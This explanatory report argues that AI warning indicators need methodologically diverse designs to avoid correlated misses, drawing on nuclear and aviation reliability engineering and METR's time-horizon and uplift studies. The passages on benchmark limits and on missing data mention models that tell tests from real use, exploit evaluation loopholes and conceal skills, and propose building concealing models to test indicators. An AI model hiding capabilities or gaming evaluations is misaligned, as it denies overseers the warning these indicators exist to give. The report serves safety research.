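# Methodological diversity as a defense against correlated failure of AI warning indicators

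## What AI warning indicators are and why several can fail at once

An AI warning indicator is a repeated measurement meant to signal, early enough for someone to act, that the capability or risk of AI systems has passed a chosen level. A developer may test the hacking skill of each new model, or a research institute may ask a panel of forecasters the same question every year. Using several indicators is safer than using one, since one may catch what another misses, but only if they do not all rest on the same assumption. If they do, a single mistake can keep all of them from signaling just when AI systems become dangerous. Engineers who build aircraft and nuclear plants faced this problem decades ago and addressed it partly by building backup systems that work in different ways.

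### What an indicator is for and who acts on it

A measurement becomes a warning indicator when someone chooses a level that counts as dangerous and sets an alert to come before AI systems reach it. For example, Google DeepMind's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), defines "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The company also plans "early warning evaluations" with an alert threshold. Crossing the threshold means that a model might reach the critical level before the company tests again.

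The threshold must be far enough below the critical level to leave time for the next test and for installing safeguards. Suppose scores on a test rise by *g* points a month, the developer runs the test every *n* months, and its safeguards take *r* months to install. If a model line scores just under the threshold today, the developer will not test it again for *n* months, and the safeguards will not be ready until *r* months after that. The threshold therefore has to be at least *g* × (*n* + *r*) points below the critical level. With a critical level of 80, a rise of 4 points a month, tests every three months and two months to install safeguards, the threshold can be at most 60. If progress then doubles in speed, a score just under 60 would pass 80 before the next test, with no warning, so the threshold would have to drop to 40.

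Developers are the first people able to act, and many have adopted "if-then commitments", which trigger particular safety or security measures when a preset capability threshold is reached. According to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026), these commitments are attractive because they settle who acts and how without anyone having to predict when. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025.

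Governments also need warning indicators. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that officials should know when to restrain AI development before anyone builds a catastrophically dangerous system or one that can automate AI research. If they don't know, a company could train and release a dangerous model that no official had heard of. Some legislators have begun to write thresholds into law. California's SB 53 requires developers to assess risks that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026). The same paper reports that most existing thresholds are still qualitative. "Meaningful uplift" in making biological weapons, for example, addresses the right concern, but two regulators could interpret it differently. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*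 (April 2026) also concluded that the field lacks real-time indicators that would give early warning of rapid capability gains.

### Misses and false alarms

An indicator can be wrong in two ways. It can fail to signal a dangerous development that has happened, which is a miss, or signal one that has not happened, which is a false alarm.

After a miss, the developer releases the model with ordinary safeguards, the government leaves its rules unchanged, and the first evidence of the error may be the harm itself. After a false alarm, people take precautions they did not need, such as delaying a release, restricting legitimate users, or regulating the wrong problem. Bengio and colleagues describe much the same choice as an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early can entrench ineffective measures and waiting for conclusive evidence can leave society exposed. The two errors often harm different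 people. Most of the harm from a miss may fall on people outside the company that built the model. A company that delays a release for more testing, however, risks losing customers to less cautious competitors, so it has a reason to prefer alarm levels that are rarely reached.

False alarms are also easier to discover than false reassurances. An alarm prompts people to investigate, and they will often find the error, whereas a reassuring result gives nobody a reason to look further.

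Lowering the alarm level reduces misses but produces more false alarms. Using several indicators also requires an alarm rule, which states how many must signal before anyone acts. Requiring only one signal out of five makes misses rarer and false alarms more common, while requiring all five has the opposite effect.

### The five methods

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks that evaluators use to score AI systems. The tasks may be exam questions, programming problems or simulated break-ins to computer systems. Developers, universities and government institutes run benchmarks, and because most of the work can be automated, they can test every new model within days of getting access. Some evaluators convert the results into a time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do the tasks that an AI system completes on half its attempts.

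An *uplift trial* measures how AI affects people's performance. Researchers randomly assign participants or their tasks to a group with AI or a group without it, then compare the results. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so a difference larger than chance would produce is the effect of the AI. Developers, academic groups and independent evaluators run these trials occasionally, since each one needs participants, supervision and weeks or months of work. Each result applies to the models that the participants used.

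*Usage and economic data* show how people use AI outside the laboratory and how that use affects firms and workers. Developers hold records of conversations, while statistical offices survey businesses about adoption. Anthropic publishes an Economic Index on the use of its Claude models, with the stated aim of giving researchers and policymakers time to prepare. For the March 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled one week of February. By the June edition, Anthropic (2026) was sampling some conversations every day, which revealed daily and hourly patterns. Usage data can also come from inside the laboratories. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends that developers track how many experiments AI agents run and what share of new code AI writes, as early signs that AI research is becoming automated.

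*Expert elicitation* is the structured collection of forecasts or judgments from chosen people. For example, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel tracks the views of AI scientists, industry leaders and policy researchers every month. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers the panel's fourth wave, on AI's contribution to AI research. A forecast becomes an indicator only when the organizers ask for it again, as they did in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which returns to a question from summer 2025 about AI's impact on society by 2040.

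An *incident report* is a record of a harm or near-harm involving an AI system in real use. Public collections include the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. *RiskLens* (2026), a tool for judging the risks of new AI products, uses a corpus of 2,034 incidents. Reports have no fixed schedule because they depend on something going wrong and someone recording it. Some reporting is becoming mandatory, as New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to report critical safety incidents.

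### Common-cause failure

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several things fail together because one shared thing went wrong. Gutierrez (2017), in *NRC Follow-up Action*, compared a dozen published definitions for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and recommended one that requires a "shared root cause". Under that definition, the things can fail in different ways.

Suppose an evaluation team wants to know whether a new model could help criminals break into company networks. It chooses three benchmarks, one on finding software flaws, one on writing attack code and one on moving through a simulated network, and sets the alarm level at 50 points on each. The team gives the model the same brief instruction throughout, allows one attempt per task and provides no tools. The model scores 22, 31 and 18, all below the alarm level. Now suppose a user who gives the model worked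 examples, lets it run its own code and allows it to try again would get 60 on all three. The tasks and scoring are sound, but the same weak prompting hid the model's ability on every benchmark.

Bengio and colleagues note that a system's performance depends heavily on the test examples and the prompt, which makes it difficult to prove with high confidence that the system cannot do something dangerous.

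Several benchmarks can give false comfort when they share a weakness. Suppose three benchmarks each have a 1 in 10 chance of missing a dangerous model. If the misses were independent, all three would miss together 1 time in 1,000. If every miss comes from the same weak prompting, all three miss together 1 time in 10. Adding a fourth benchmark would lower the chance that all of them miss to 1 in 10,000 if the misses were independent, but leave it at 1 in 10 if they all came from the same prompting. The NRC's 2010 report *Diversity Strategies for Nuclear Power Plant Instrumentation and Control Systems* defines common-cause failures as those whose joint probability can't be found by multiplying their separate probabilities.

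The same work separates a common-cause failure into a hidden fault that several systems share and a trigger that activates it. In the example, the fault is weak prompting. A team could use its standard instruction for years without consequence while models are so limited that no prompt would get them near the alarm level. The trigger is the first model that has the dangerous skill but shows it only under better prompting. A long record of correct "safe" readings is therefore poor evidence that the indicators will work once such a model arrives.

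### Redundancy and design diversity

Redundancy, which means having several copies of the same thing, protects well against accidents that affect one copy at a time, such as a crashed test run or an unlucky sample of tasks. It does not protect against a fault that all the copies share. According to one of the definitions that Gutierrez collected, identical subsystems failing together defeats the purpose of redundancy.

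Design diversity means building the redundant channels in different ways, so that one design fault does not disable them all. For AI indicators, this means using different methods to answer the same question. The team in the example could give one group of novices access to the model and another group only ordinary tools, then compare how far each gets into a practice network. The novices write their own prompts and try again when they fail, so the result does not depend on the team's standard instruction, though the novices might also prompt badly.

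Using diversity to guard against correlated failure is an idea from aircraft and nuclear plant design. According to NRC guidance, concern about correlated failures in reactor protection systems was on record by early 1969. US design rules now require reactor builders to use different functions, components or operating principles, as far as practical, so that the protection system keeps working. Airbus used a similar approach in the A320, certified in 1988, which has two kinds of flight control computer built by different suppliers around different microprocessors. Each computer has one channel that issues commands and another that checks them, and separate teams programmed the two in different languages.

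The Space Shuttle shows why redundant systems are sometimes built independently. Four of its computers ran the same flight software and compared their outputs, so that three could outvote one that had broken. In a simulator session, all four locked up during an abort sequence because a counter in the program did not reset. Voting could not help, since all four had the same error. NASA had prepared for this kind of fault by ordering a simpler backup program for a fifth computer from programmers who were not allowed to reuse the original code.

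Engineers have sometimes limited diversity because of its drawbacks. For the 777, certified in 1995, Boeing used three different microprocessors and three different compilers (programs that translate source code into machine code) but had one team write a single source program. Boeing judged that several teams would be hard to manage, that keeping them apart would stop people from correcting errors in the requirements, and that separately written programs would still share mistakes. Experiments have tested how far that last point holds.

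The analogy with AI is imperfect. A reactor's protection channels measure quantities such as pressure, and engineers know roughly which values are dangerous. Jackson and colleagues point out that classical risk assessment assumes people can identify the ways of failing in advance, an assumption that poorly fits general-purpose AI systems in open-ended settings. Applying different methods to "the same question" also takes some care. Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, distinguish laboratory tests, which address what a model can do in principle; pilots and incident reports, which show what happened in a particular place; and long-running monitoring across many sites, which tracks cumulative effects. A benchmark and an incident database can therefore disagree without either being wrong. Whoever assembles a diverse set of methods has to settle the question first, then work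 out what each method's result implies about it.

### Why no single AI measurement is enough

Bengio and colleagues explain why AI lacks a single trusted measure. They describe an "evaluation gap," in which tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. Developers may have trained a model on the test questions, which inflates its score. Many benchmarks are out of date or cover a narrow range of tasks, and no test designer can foresee every use. Systems also succeed at hard tasks while failing at some easier ones, so a single number describes their ability badly.

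Benchmark scores can err in either direction. Laboratory scores often overstate what a system achieves in real work, which makes false alarms more likely. Bengio and colleagues also report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so evaluators could miss dangerous capabilities before release. Evaluators cannot correct a benchmark by adding a fixed safety margin because they do not know the size or even the direction of the error.

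Risk modelers, who try to turn such measurements into estimates of harm, would like to use several kinds of evidence but mostly use one. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) list four kinds: benchmarks, uplift studies, incident reports and red-teaming, in which experts try to elicit specific harmful behavior from a system. They consider red-teaming and uplift studies the most comprehensive, but also expensive, tied to particular models and quickly obsolete. Incident reports specific to AI are too scarce for robust statistics. Their study relies on benchmarks, which are cheap, automatic and comparable across systems, and they intend for modelers to add the other kinds as the data improve.

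For each step in an imagined cyberattack, Murray and colleagues ask experts how likely the attackers would be to succeed if a given benchmark task were the hardest one their AI could solve. The experts answer alone, discuss their answers, revise them, and give a range as well as a best guess. The modelers can then use these answers to look up a new model's risk from its benchmark results. This process combines benchmarks with expert judgment, but a second method protects against a missed warning only if it can raise the alarm by itself. If weak prompting lowers the benchmark score, the lookup gives a low risk, and the experts can't correct it because they judged a hypothetical system, not the new model.

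Jackson and colleagues, drawing on a workshop of 22 specialists, sort the available data into experimental results, historical records and expert estimates. They think combining all three will be desirable, and they list how to select and aggregate them among the field's open problems.

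## How much unlike methods reduce the chance of a shared miss

In the 1980s, some software engineers proposed making critical programs safer by having several teams write the same program. Engineers argued over how much protection this design diversity gives, and their experiments and the mathematics that followed are still the best evidence on the question.

### The joint miss rate of two indicators

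Suppose indicator A misses a dangerous development with probability *p*₁ and indicator B with probability *p*₂, and a signal from either is enough for the developer to act. The developer then gets no warning only when both miss, and

P(both miss) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ + covariance

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, derive the same expression for two versions of a safety program. The product is the joint miss rate of independent indicators. The covariance corrects for dependence. It is positive when the two miss together more often than independent indicators would, and negative when they do so less often. A correlation, *ρ*, is easier to judge than a covariance, and the two are linked by

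covariance = *ρ* × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

Suppose indicators A and B each miss 20% of dangerous developments. If their misses are uncorrelated, both miss the same development 4% of the time. A positive correlation raises this rate by the correlation times 0.16 (0.2 × 0.8), so the shared miss rate is 5.6% at a correlation of 0.1 and 12% at 0.5. At 0.5, B misses 60% of the developments that A misses, so it fails to catch A's errors more often than not.

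Lowering the correlation can help as much as improving the indicators. Starting from a 12% chance of a shared miss, a team could halve both miss rates to 10% and leave the correlation at 0.5, which gives 5.5%. Cutting the correlation to 0.1 and keeping the miss rates at 20% gives 5.6%. Correlation also raises the chance of a shared miss by a larger factor when the indicators are better. Two independent indicators that each miss 1% of developments would both miss 1 in 10,000, and a correlation of 0.1 raises that to about 11 in 10,000.

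When nobody knows the correlation, the joint miss rate could be as high as the smaller of the two individual rates.

All these figures assume that one signal is enough for the developer to act. If the developer waits for both indicators, it fails to act whenever either one misses. That happens 36% of the time when the indicators are independent and 28% of the time when their correlation is 0.5. Correlation reduces misses under this rule because the indicators tend to signal together.

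### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority output. Its supporters assumed that separately written versions would fail independently.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a test of whether programs written independently also fail independently. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification. The program decides from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. It checks 15 conditions, such as whether a set of radar reflections fits inside a circle of a given radius. Students could use any reference book but could not discuss the project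 with one another. The researchers accepted a program only after it passed 200 random tests. They generated a different 200 for each program so that the tests would not filter the same errors out of all of them.

Knight and Leveson then ran the accepted programs on one million random inputs. For each input, they compared all 241 outputs with those of a reference program, which had already been tested on several million cases. Any difference counted as a failure. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of the inputs.

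Two or more of the 27 programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight programs failed together. Independent programs with the same failure rates would have failed together about 127 times, according to the calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The difference is about 100 standard deviations, so chance cannot explain it. Shared teaching does not explain it either, since the common faults that Knight and Leveson analyzed all involved programs from both universities.

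The researchers found 45 faults, about half of which involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles when they should have compared the angles. The two comparisons agree in exact arithmetic but can differ at the limited precision the program had to use. When checking whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one programmer allowed for an angle of zero but forgot that it can also be 180 degrees. One program with this fault failed on 231 inputs and another on 37, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those. The programmers had misunderstood the same piece of geometry without copying from one another.

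Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, calculated from Knight and Leveson's data that a majority vote among three programs still failed about 19 times less often, on average, than a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the gain would have been more than 600 times. The paper also reports gains of between 2 and 64 times for 20 programs from a later NASA experiment, depending on the operating conditions. In that experiment, the gains were generally smaller where the programs were more reliable, the opposite of the trend in Knight and Leveson's data. An engineer therefore cannot assume that the gain from one project will apply to the next.

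### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and several of his former students published a series of objections. Knight and Leveson quoted and answered these one by one in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The critics said that their own experiments, run under a stricter method, had produced different results. In one UCLA project, the teams removed 82 faults before accepting the programs, and only one pair was identical. Knight and Leveson replied that what matters is whether programs fail on the same inputs, not whether their faults are identical. In their own data, many joint failures came from faults with no visible connection, sometimes in unrelated parts of the programs. They could find no sign that the UCLA group had tested for joint failures. A NASA team that included John Kelly, one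 of the critics, had done so on programs written by a method close to UCLA's, and it also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

Avizienis and his colleagues also blamed casual work by classroom programmers, too little testing and a problem too small to allow much diversity. Knight and Leveson answered that the students had tested their programs before the 200 acceptance tests, and that the average program failed on only 0.07% of inputs, a lower rate than any UCLA had published. The UCLA specification was longer mainly because it prescribed algorithms, which left its programmers less room to differ. One participant with more than ten years of professional programming experience and a student with none made faults that caused failures on the same inputs.

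A third objection was about what counts as a failure. Mark Joseph, one of the former students, argued that a voting system gives a wrong answer only when several versions make similar errors, since the voter can detect versions that disagree. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no answer has failed too. The objection does not apply to warning indicators, because a miss takes only one form. When two indicators both miss, neither gives a warning, so nobody sees a disagreement to investigate.

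Knight and Leveson had the stronger case on independence, since their critics had no data showing that a stricter method produces independent failures. The critics were right that stricter methods can reduce shared faults. Bishop's *Review of Software Design Diversity* (1995) describes a later experiment with tighter rules on communication and much more testing, which left two similar faults across 12 programs, compared with eight across Knight and Leveson's 27. But majority voting in the later experiment reduced failures by a factor of only about 13 on average, or 58 if the voting system could also correct errors along the way.

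Bishop also suspects that the interceptor problem is close to a worst case. The program combines many conditions with a logical "or", so an error in one condition changes the result only when all the others are false. Unrelated errors in different programs therefore become visible on the same inputs. AI indicators could behave similarly. An obviously dangerous model will set off even badly designed benchmarks and uplift trials, so their flaws matter only for models whose abilities are harder to see, which both would miss.

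AI coding tools have made the experiment easy to repeat. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to five coding agents, which ran 23 models in total, and asked for programs in three languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the acceptance test. Across a million inputs, two or more of these programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if they had failed independently. Many of the programs computed the circle that passes through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them. This mistake appeared in all three languages and in the work of several agents. Among pairs of programs in different languages where both failed at least once, more than half failed on exactly the same inputs.

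Majority voting lowered the average number of failures from 387 for one program to 131 for three. Most of the gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times. No group of three programs failed more than 419 times, but an ordinary faulty program failed about as often alone, so voting did not remove the common mistake.

### Why separate teams still fail together

People who have never met can make the same mistakes because some cases are harder for everyone. Eckhardt and Lee modeled this in 1985, and Littlewood and colleagues explain the model in their 2001 review. Each situation *x* has a difficulty *θ*(*x*), the probability that a randomly chosen program fails in it. The argument applies equally to indicators that miss.

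Take two indicators built by teams with no contact, using the same general method. In a particular situation *x*, each misses with probability *θ*(*x*), and knowing that one has missed says nothing more about the other. Both therefore miss with probability *θ*(*x*)². Nobody knows in advance which situation will arise, so the overall joint miss rate is the average of *θ*(*x*)² across all situations, weighted by how likely they are. The average of a squared quantity equals the square of its average plus its variance, so

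P(both miss) = (average *θ*)² + variance of *θ*

If some situations are harder than others, the variance in difficulty is positive, so even indicators built by completely separate teams will miss together more often than they would if their misses were statistically independent.

Suppose dangerous developments come in two equally likely kinds. In the first, a model shows its skill openly, and indicators A and B each miss it 5% of the time. In the second, the skill appears only after long and patient use, and each indicator misses it 35% of the time. Each indicator still misses 20% overall, as before. If their misses are independent within each kind, both miss with probability (0.05² + 0.35²) ÷ 2 = 6.25%, compared with 4% if their misses were independent overall. The extra 2.25 percentage points equal the variance of the miss rate between the two kinds, 0.15². Once A has missed a development,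 the odds are seven to one that it was of the second kind, which makes B more likely to miss it too.

Using a second method helps least when failures are concentrated in rare hard cases. In a small worked example by Littlewood and colleagues, every failure falls on the hardest 1% of the situations a program meets. One program fails 0.58% of the time. Two separately written programs fail together 0.37% of the time, compared with about 0.003% if their failures were independent, so the second program removes only about a third of the failures.

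### Methods that are strong in different places

Eckhardt and Lee's teams all work in the same way, so whatever is hard for one is hard for the rest. In 1989 Littlewood and Miller gave each method its own difficulty, *θ*_A(*x*) and *θ*_B(*x*), and the formula became

P(both miss) = average *θ*_A × average *θ*_B + covariance of *θ*_A and *θ*_B

A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative, so two methods can miss together less often than independent ones would. Method A from the example misses 5% of the open kind and 35% of the patient-use kind. Suppose method B misses 35% of the open kind and 5% of the patient-use kind. B might be a months-long trial that reveals what patient users can do but has too few participants to detect some effects that a benchmark would pick up immediately. Each method still misses 20% overall, but the chance that both miss is 0.05 × 0.35 = 1.75% for either kind,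 compared with 4% if they were independent.

Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming such a negative covariance in a real project. Littlewood and Miller calculated a positive covariance from Knight and Leveson's programs, treating the two universities as two methods. It was negative in another experiment, in which researchers had deliberately planted errors in programs. Bishop shows how a negative covariance can arise with an example from a follow-up to a reactor-protection experiment. Some pairs of faults almost never caused a joint failure, because one program's fault could only produce a wrong 1 and the other's only a wrong 0. Triangulation relies on the same advantage, using methods whose errors push in opposite directions.

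Mixing methods helps even without a negative covariance. The joint miss rate of a mixed pair is never higher than the average of the rates for a pair that uses only method A and a pair that uses only method B. Littlewood and Miller also proved that when there are more indicators than methods, and the methods are equally good, spreading the indicators as evenly as possible is best. With five indicators and three methods, a split of two, two and one is better than three, one and one. The proof holds when one signal is enough to raise the alarm. When two signals out of three must agree, mixing methods can increase the chance of a miss.

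Diversity also does not make up for a poor method. Suppose the partner for A misses 90% of the open kind and 30% of the patient-use kind. The pair then misses (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.35 × 0.3) ÷ 2 = 7.5% of developments, while two copies of method A built by separate teams would miss 6.25%. The pair does worse even though the partner is very different from A and slightly better on the hard cases, and the covariance is negative.

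### When one cause silences every indicator

Some situations are so hard that no indicator can signal. For instance, every evaluator might have received a weaker version of a model than the one the developer later released. Let *c* be the probability that a shared cause of this sort silences all the indicators. Let *r* be an indicator's residual miss rate, meaning how often it misses when no shared cause is at work. If the indicators are independent apart from the shared cause, then

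P(all miss) = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *r*₁ × *r*₂ × … × *r*ₙ

Every added indicator shrinks the product and leaves *c* untouched, so the joint miss rate can never fall below *c*.

The beta-factor model, which reliability engineers use, is closely related to this formula. It assumes that a component fails with total probability *p* and that a fraction *β* of its failures have a cause that disables all the components. Setting *c* = *βp* and *r* = (*p* − *c*) ÷ (1 − *c*) turns the beta-factor model into the formula above. For two components and a small *p*, the probability that both fail is close to *βp* + [(1 − *β*)*p*]². Using *β* requires estimating what share of an indicator's misses the others would also have, while using *c* requires estimating how likely the shared cause is.

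Suppose again that each indicator misses 20% of developments, and that a quarter of those misses have a shared cause. Then *c* is 5% and *r* is about 15.8%. The table compares the chance that every indicator misses under three assumptions.

| Indicators | Independent | Two kinds of development (5% and 35% misses) | Shared cause (*c* = 5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 6.25% | 7.4% |
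| 3 | 0.8% | 2.2% | 5.4% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 0.3% | 5.0% |

With a shared cause, going from two indicators to five lowers the joint miss rate from 7.4% to 5.0%. Cutting *c* from 5% to 1% with only two indicators lowers it to 3.5%. Unlike methods help mainly by reducing *c*, because few causes can disable all of them. The same formula can compare whole portfolios of indicators, but its accuracy depends on the estimate of *c*, which nobody has measured for AI indicators.

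### Separate teams, forced differences and a shared specification

Engineers can keep the teams building each version apart and let differences arise by chance, or they can decide in advance how the versions will differ. Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *A discussion of practices for enhancing diversity in software designs*, regard separating the teams as the basic step and think most further differences are probably worthwhile if they cost little. They found no statistical evidence on which differences work best. There are too many combinations to test, and an experiment on one system would not show whether the same choice works on another. They agree with the common view that high-level differences, such as having two channels do different things, deserve more trust than low-level ones, such as writing the same program in two languages.

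The best-known list of differences comes from US nuclear guidance. *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems*, which Preckshot wrote for the NRC in 1994, describes six kinds of difference. The right-hand column gives the nearest equivalent of each for AI indicators.

| Kind of diversity | In a reactor | For AI indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Human | Different people design or calibrate the channels | Different evaluation teams |
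| Design | Different approaches to the same problem | A benchmark and an uplift trial on the same skill |
| Software | Different groups write separate programs | Separately written testing and scoring code |
| Functional | Systems with different physical functions and overlapping safety effects | No close match, since indicators warn but do not act |
| Signal | Different measured quantities, such as neutron flux and pressure | Test scores and incident counts |
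| Equipment | Sufficiently unlike hardware | Different tools for running the models |

Preckshot warns that buying from different suppliers does not guarantee different equipment. Many computers use the same chips, and two suppliers may sell the same circuit board under their own labels. Similarly, two evaluation institutes can run the same tasks on the same testing software and publish separate results.

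Nuclear regulators have not found a reliable way to decide how much diversity is enough. A 1996 US guideline, quoted by the National Academies, accepted a design as adequately diverse if the programming language, hardware, function, signal and design team all differed. It also accepted designs with much less diversity, including systems from different vendors that perform the same function. The NRC's 2010 report on diversity strategies offered a way to score a design, but the NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) notes that nobody has benchmarked the method and that it should not be the only basis for claiming adequate diversity. The IAEA reports that countries have not agreed on an adequate level.

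No kind of diversity in the list helps if every channel correctly carries out the same wrong requirement. Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp (2023), in *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure*, a review from the UK's defence laboratory, name this as a problem that N-version programming cannot solve. In a German reactor experiment reported by Bishop, three teams worked from one specification. Specification errors accounted for 12 of the 104 faults found, but for 10 of the 18 left after acceptance testing. In another project, teams in England, Norway and Finland wrote a reactor protection program. By the time they compared their programs, testing had removed the programmers' own mistakes, and every remaining fault came from gaps or ambiguities in the requirements. For AI indicators, the equivalent of a shared specification is a shared list of the dangers worth measuring.

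### Where the comparison with AI indicators breaks down

The same formulas apply to AI indicators because they concern only whether events happen together. AI methods also start with an advantage, since a benchmark and an incident database differ far more than Knight and Leveson's Pascal programs, which were written from the same six pages. They are closer to a reactor's separate pressure and neutron sensors. Littlewood and colleagues caution that even channels this different may not fail independently, since their designers may find the same situations difficult.

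The comparison is weakest on evidence. Knight and Leveson could count 1,255 joint failures because they had a million inputs and a reference program that gave the right answer for each one. AI evaluators have no such reference and few dangerous developments to test against, possibly none for some risks. When every indicator is quiet, they can't tell straight away whether all the indicators missed something or there was nothing to find.

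Researchers cannot get enough cases to measure how often two indicators miss the same dangerous development. Suppose they already knew that each indicator misses 20% of such developments. They would need about 1,000 dangerous developments with known outcomes to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a correlation of 0.1 from independence at the usual 5% significance level. To claim with 95% confidence that both indicators miss the same development less than 5% of the time, they would need 59 consecutive dangerous developments in which at least one indicator signaled.

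Aviation has far more data and still faces this problem. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can justify assuming that failures are independent at the very high reliability that life-critical software needs. Ashmore and colleagues describe an Airbus A330 whose three primary flight control computers failed almost simultaneously as it landed in Taipei in June 2020. The pilots stopped it about 30 feet before the end of the runway. The software had supported more than 8.7 million flight cycles without another event of this type. AI systems also change with every release, and a model that recognizes a test might hide the same skill from several different kinds of test.

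Evaluators could create some of the missing cases, much as software researchers planted errors in programs. They could train models to have a dangerous skill and conceal it, then record which indicators give a warning. About 60 such models would probably be enough to detect a correlation of 0.5, but not one of 0.1. The results would cover only the kinds of concealment that someone had thought to build, and only tests run before release. Nobody can responsibly release such a model to find out whether incident reports or usage data would expose it.

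## What benchmarks and uplift trials assume, and how each goes wrong

Nobody can yet count how often two AI indicators miss the same dangerous development. Evaluators can still write down what each method needs in order to read correctly, then look for conditions that appear under more than one method. An audit of this kind produces one entry per method, and each entry answers four questions:

1. What must be true for the method to read correctly?
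2. If one of those conditions is false, does the method tend toward a miss or a false alarm?
3. How old is the reading when people act on it?
4. What would evaluators notice if the condition were false?

The second question needs a separate answer for each condition, because one method can err in both directions. The age of a result matters because the result describes the models that evaluators tested, and people may already be using newer ones. Answering the last question requires evidence that people can collect without knowing the true danger. If a condition could fail without visible signs, evaluators need another method that does not depend on that condition.

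Programming is a good field to audit first because METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has studied similar programming work with a benchmark, human reviewers and randomized trials.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how its staff estimate a time horizon. They use self-contained tasks whose success a computer can check, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks, and the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that limits the pull of a few very slow attempts, becomes each task's length. An AI agent, meaning a model with software that lets it run commands and edit files, then makes six separate attempts at each task. METR fits a curve to the results, which has the form

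P(success) = 1 ÷ [1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)ˢ]

Here *t* is the human time for a task, *h* is the time horizon, and *s* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives a 50% success rate. The model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as *h* if *s* is 1, and half as long if *s* is 2.

The choice of curve affects the horizon estimates. In a March note on modeling assumptions, METR (2026) explained that its curve is very sensitive to how models do on very easy tasks, which tends to make the slope too shallow. For recent models, other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

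A time horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an AI works by itself, and agents usually finish several times faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, so the odds on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A danger that depends on one particular skill could therefore arrive well before the average reaches the alarm level.

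### Why developers slowed down when the time horizon was an hour

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* introduced the time-horizon measure in March 2025, when time horizons were doubling about every seven months and the longest was about an hour. Anyone relying on that number alone would have expected AI to speed up programmers whose tasks take about an hour.

Between February and June 2025, METR ran a randomized trial with 16 experienced developers and 246 tasks from open-source projects they already worked on. The developers described each task in advance, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on it, and the developers recorded how long it took. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer (METR, 2026), but the developers believed AI had made them faster.

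Part of the explanation is that the benchmark tasks differ from the developers' own work. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours, because nobody attempting them knows the code beforehand. The developers in the trial knew their projects well and had less to gain from an assistant that worked like a newcomer.

Scoring is another part. For its *Research Update*, METR gave 18 tasks from two of the projects in the trial to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the Anthropic model with the one-hour horizon. METR scored the agent's work twice, first with the tests that the human author of each change had written, and then by reading the code as a project maintainer would. The agent passed the tests on 38% of attempts. The curve above, with a horizon of one hour and *s* equal to 1, predicts 43% for a task of 1.3 hours, the average length. So when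 scored by tests, these tasks were about as hard as the benchmark's.

The human reviewers read 15 submissions and judged none ready to merge, including the four that had passed the machine tests. Every submission had at least three of five kinds of problem, such as missing documentation, thin test coverage or poor formatting. The four that had passed all lacked adequate tests of their own. Passing and failing submissions had similar problems except in whether the core logic worked, so the score was a poor guide to the rest of the work.

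The scoring gap does not fully explain the slowdown. METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make an agent's submission mergeable, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests, whereas the original work took about 78 minutes. By these estimates, starting from the agent's submission should still have saved time. But the estimates are rough, did not come from the original developers, and leave out the time people spend writing instructions, waiting, and reading code they did not write. The agent was also basic, and the projects had unusually strict standards.

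### What maintainers would accept

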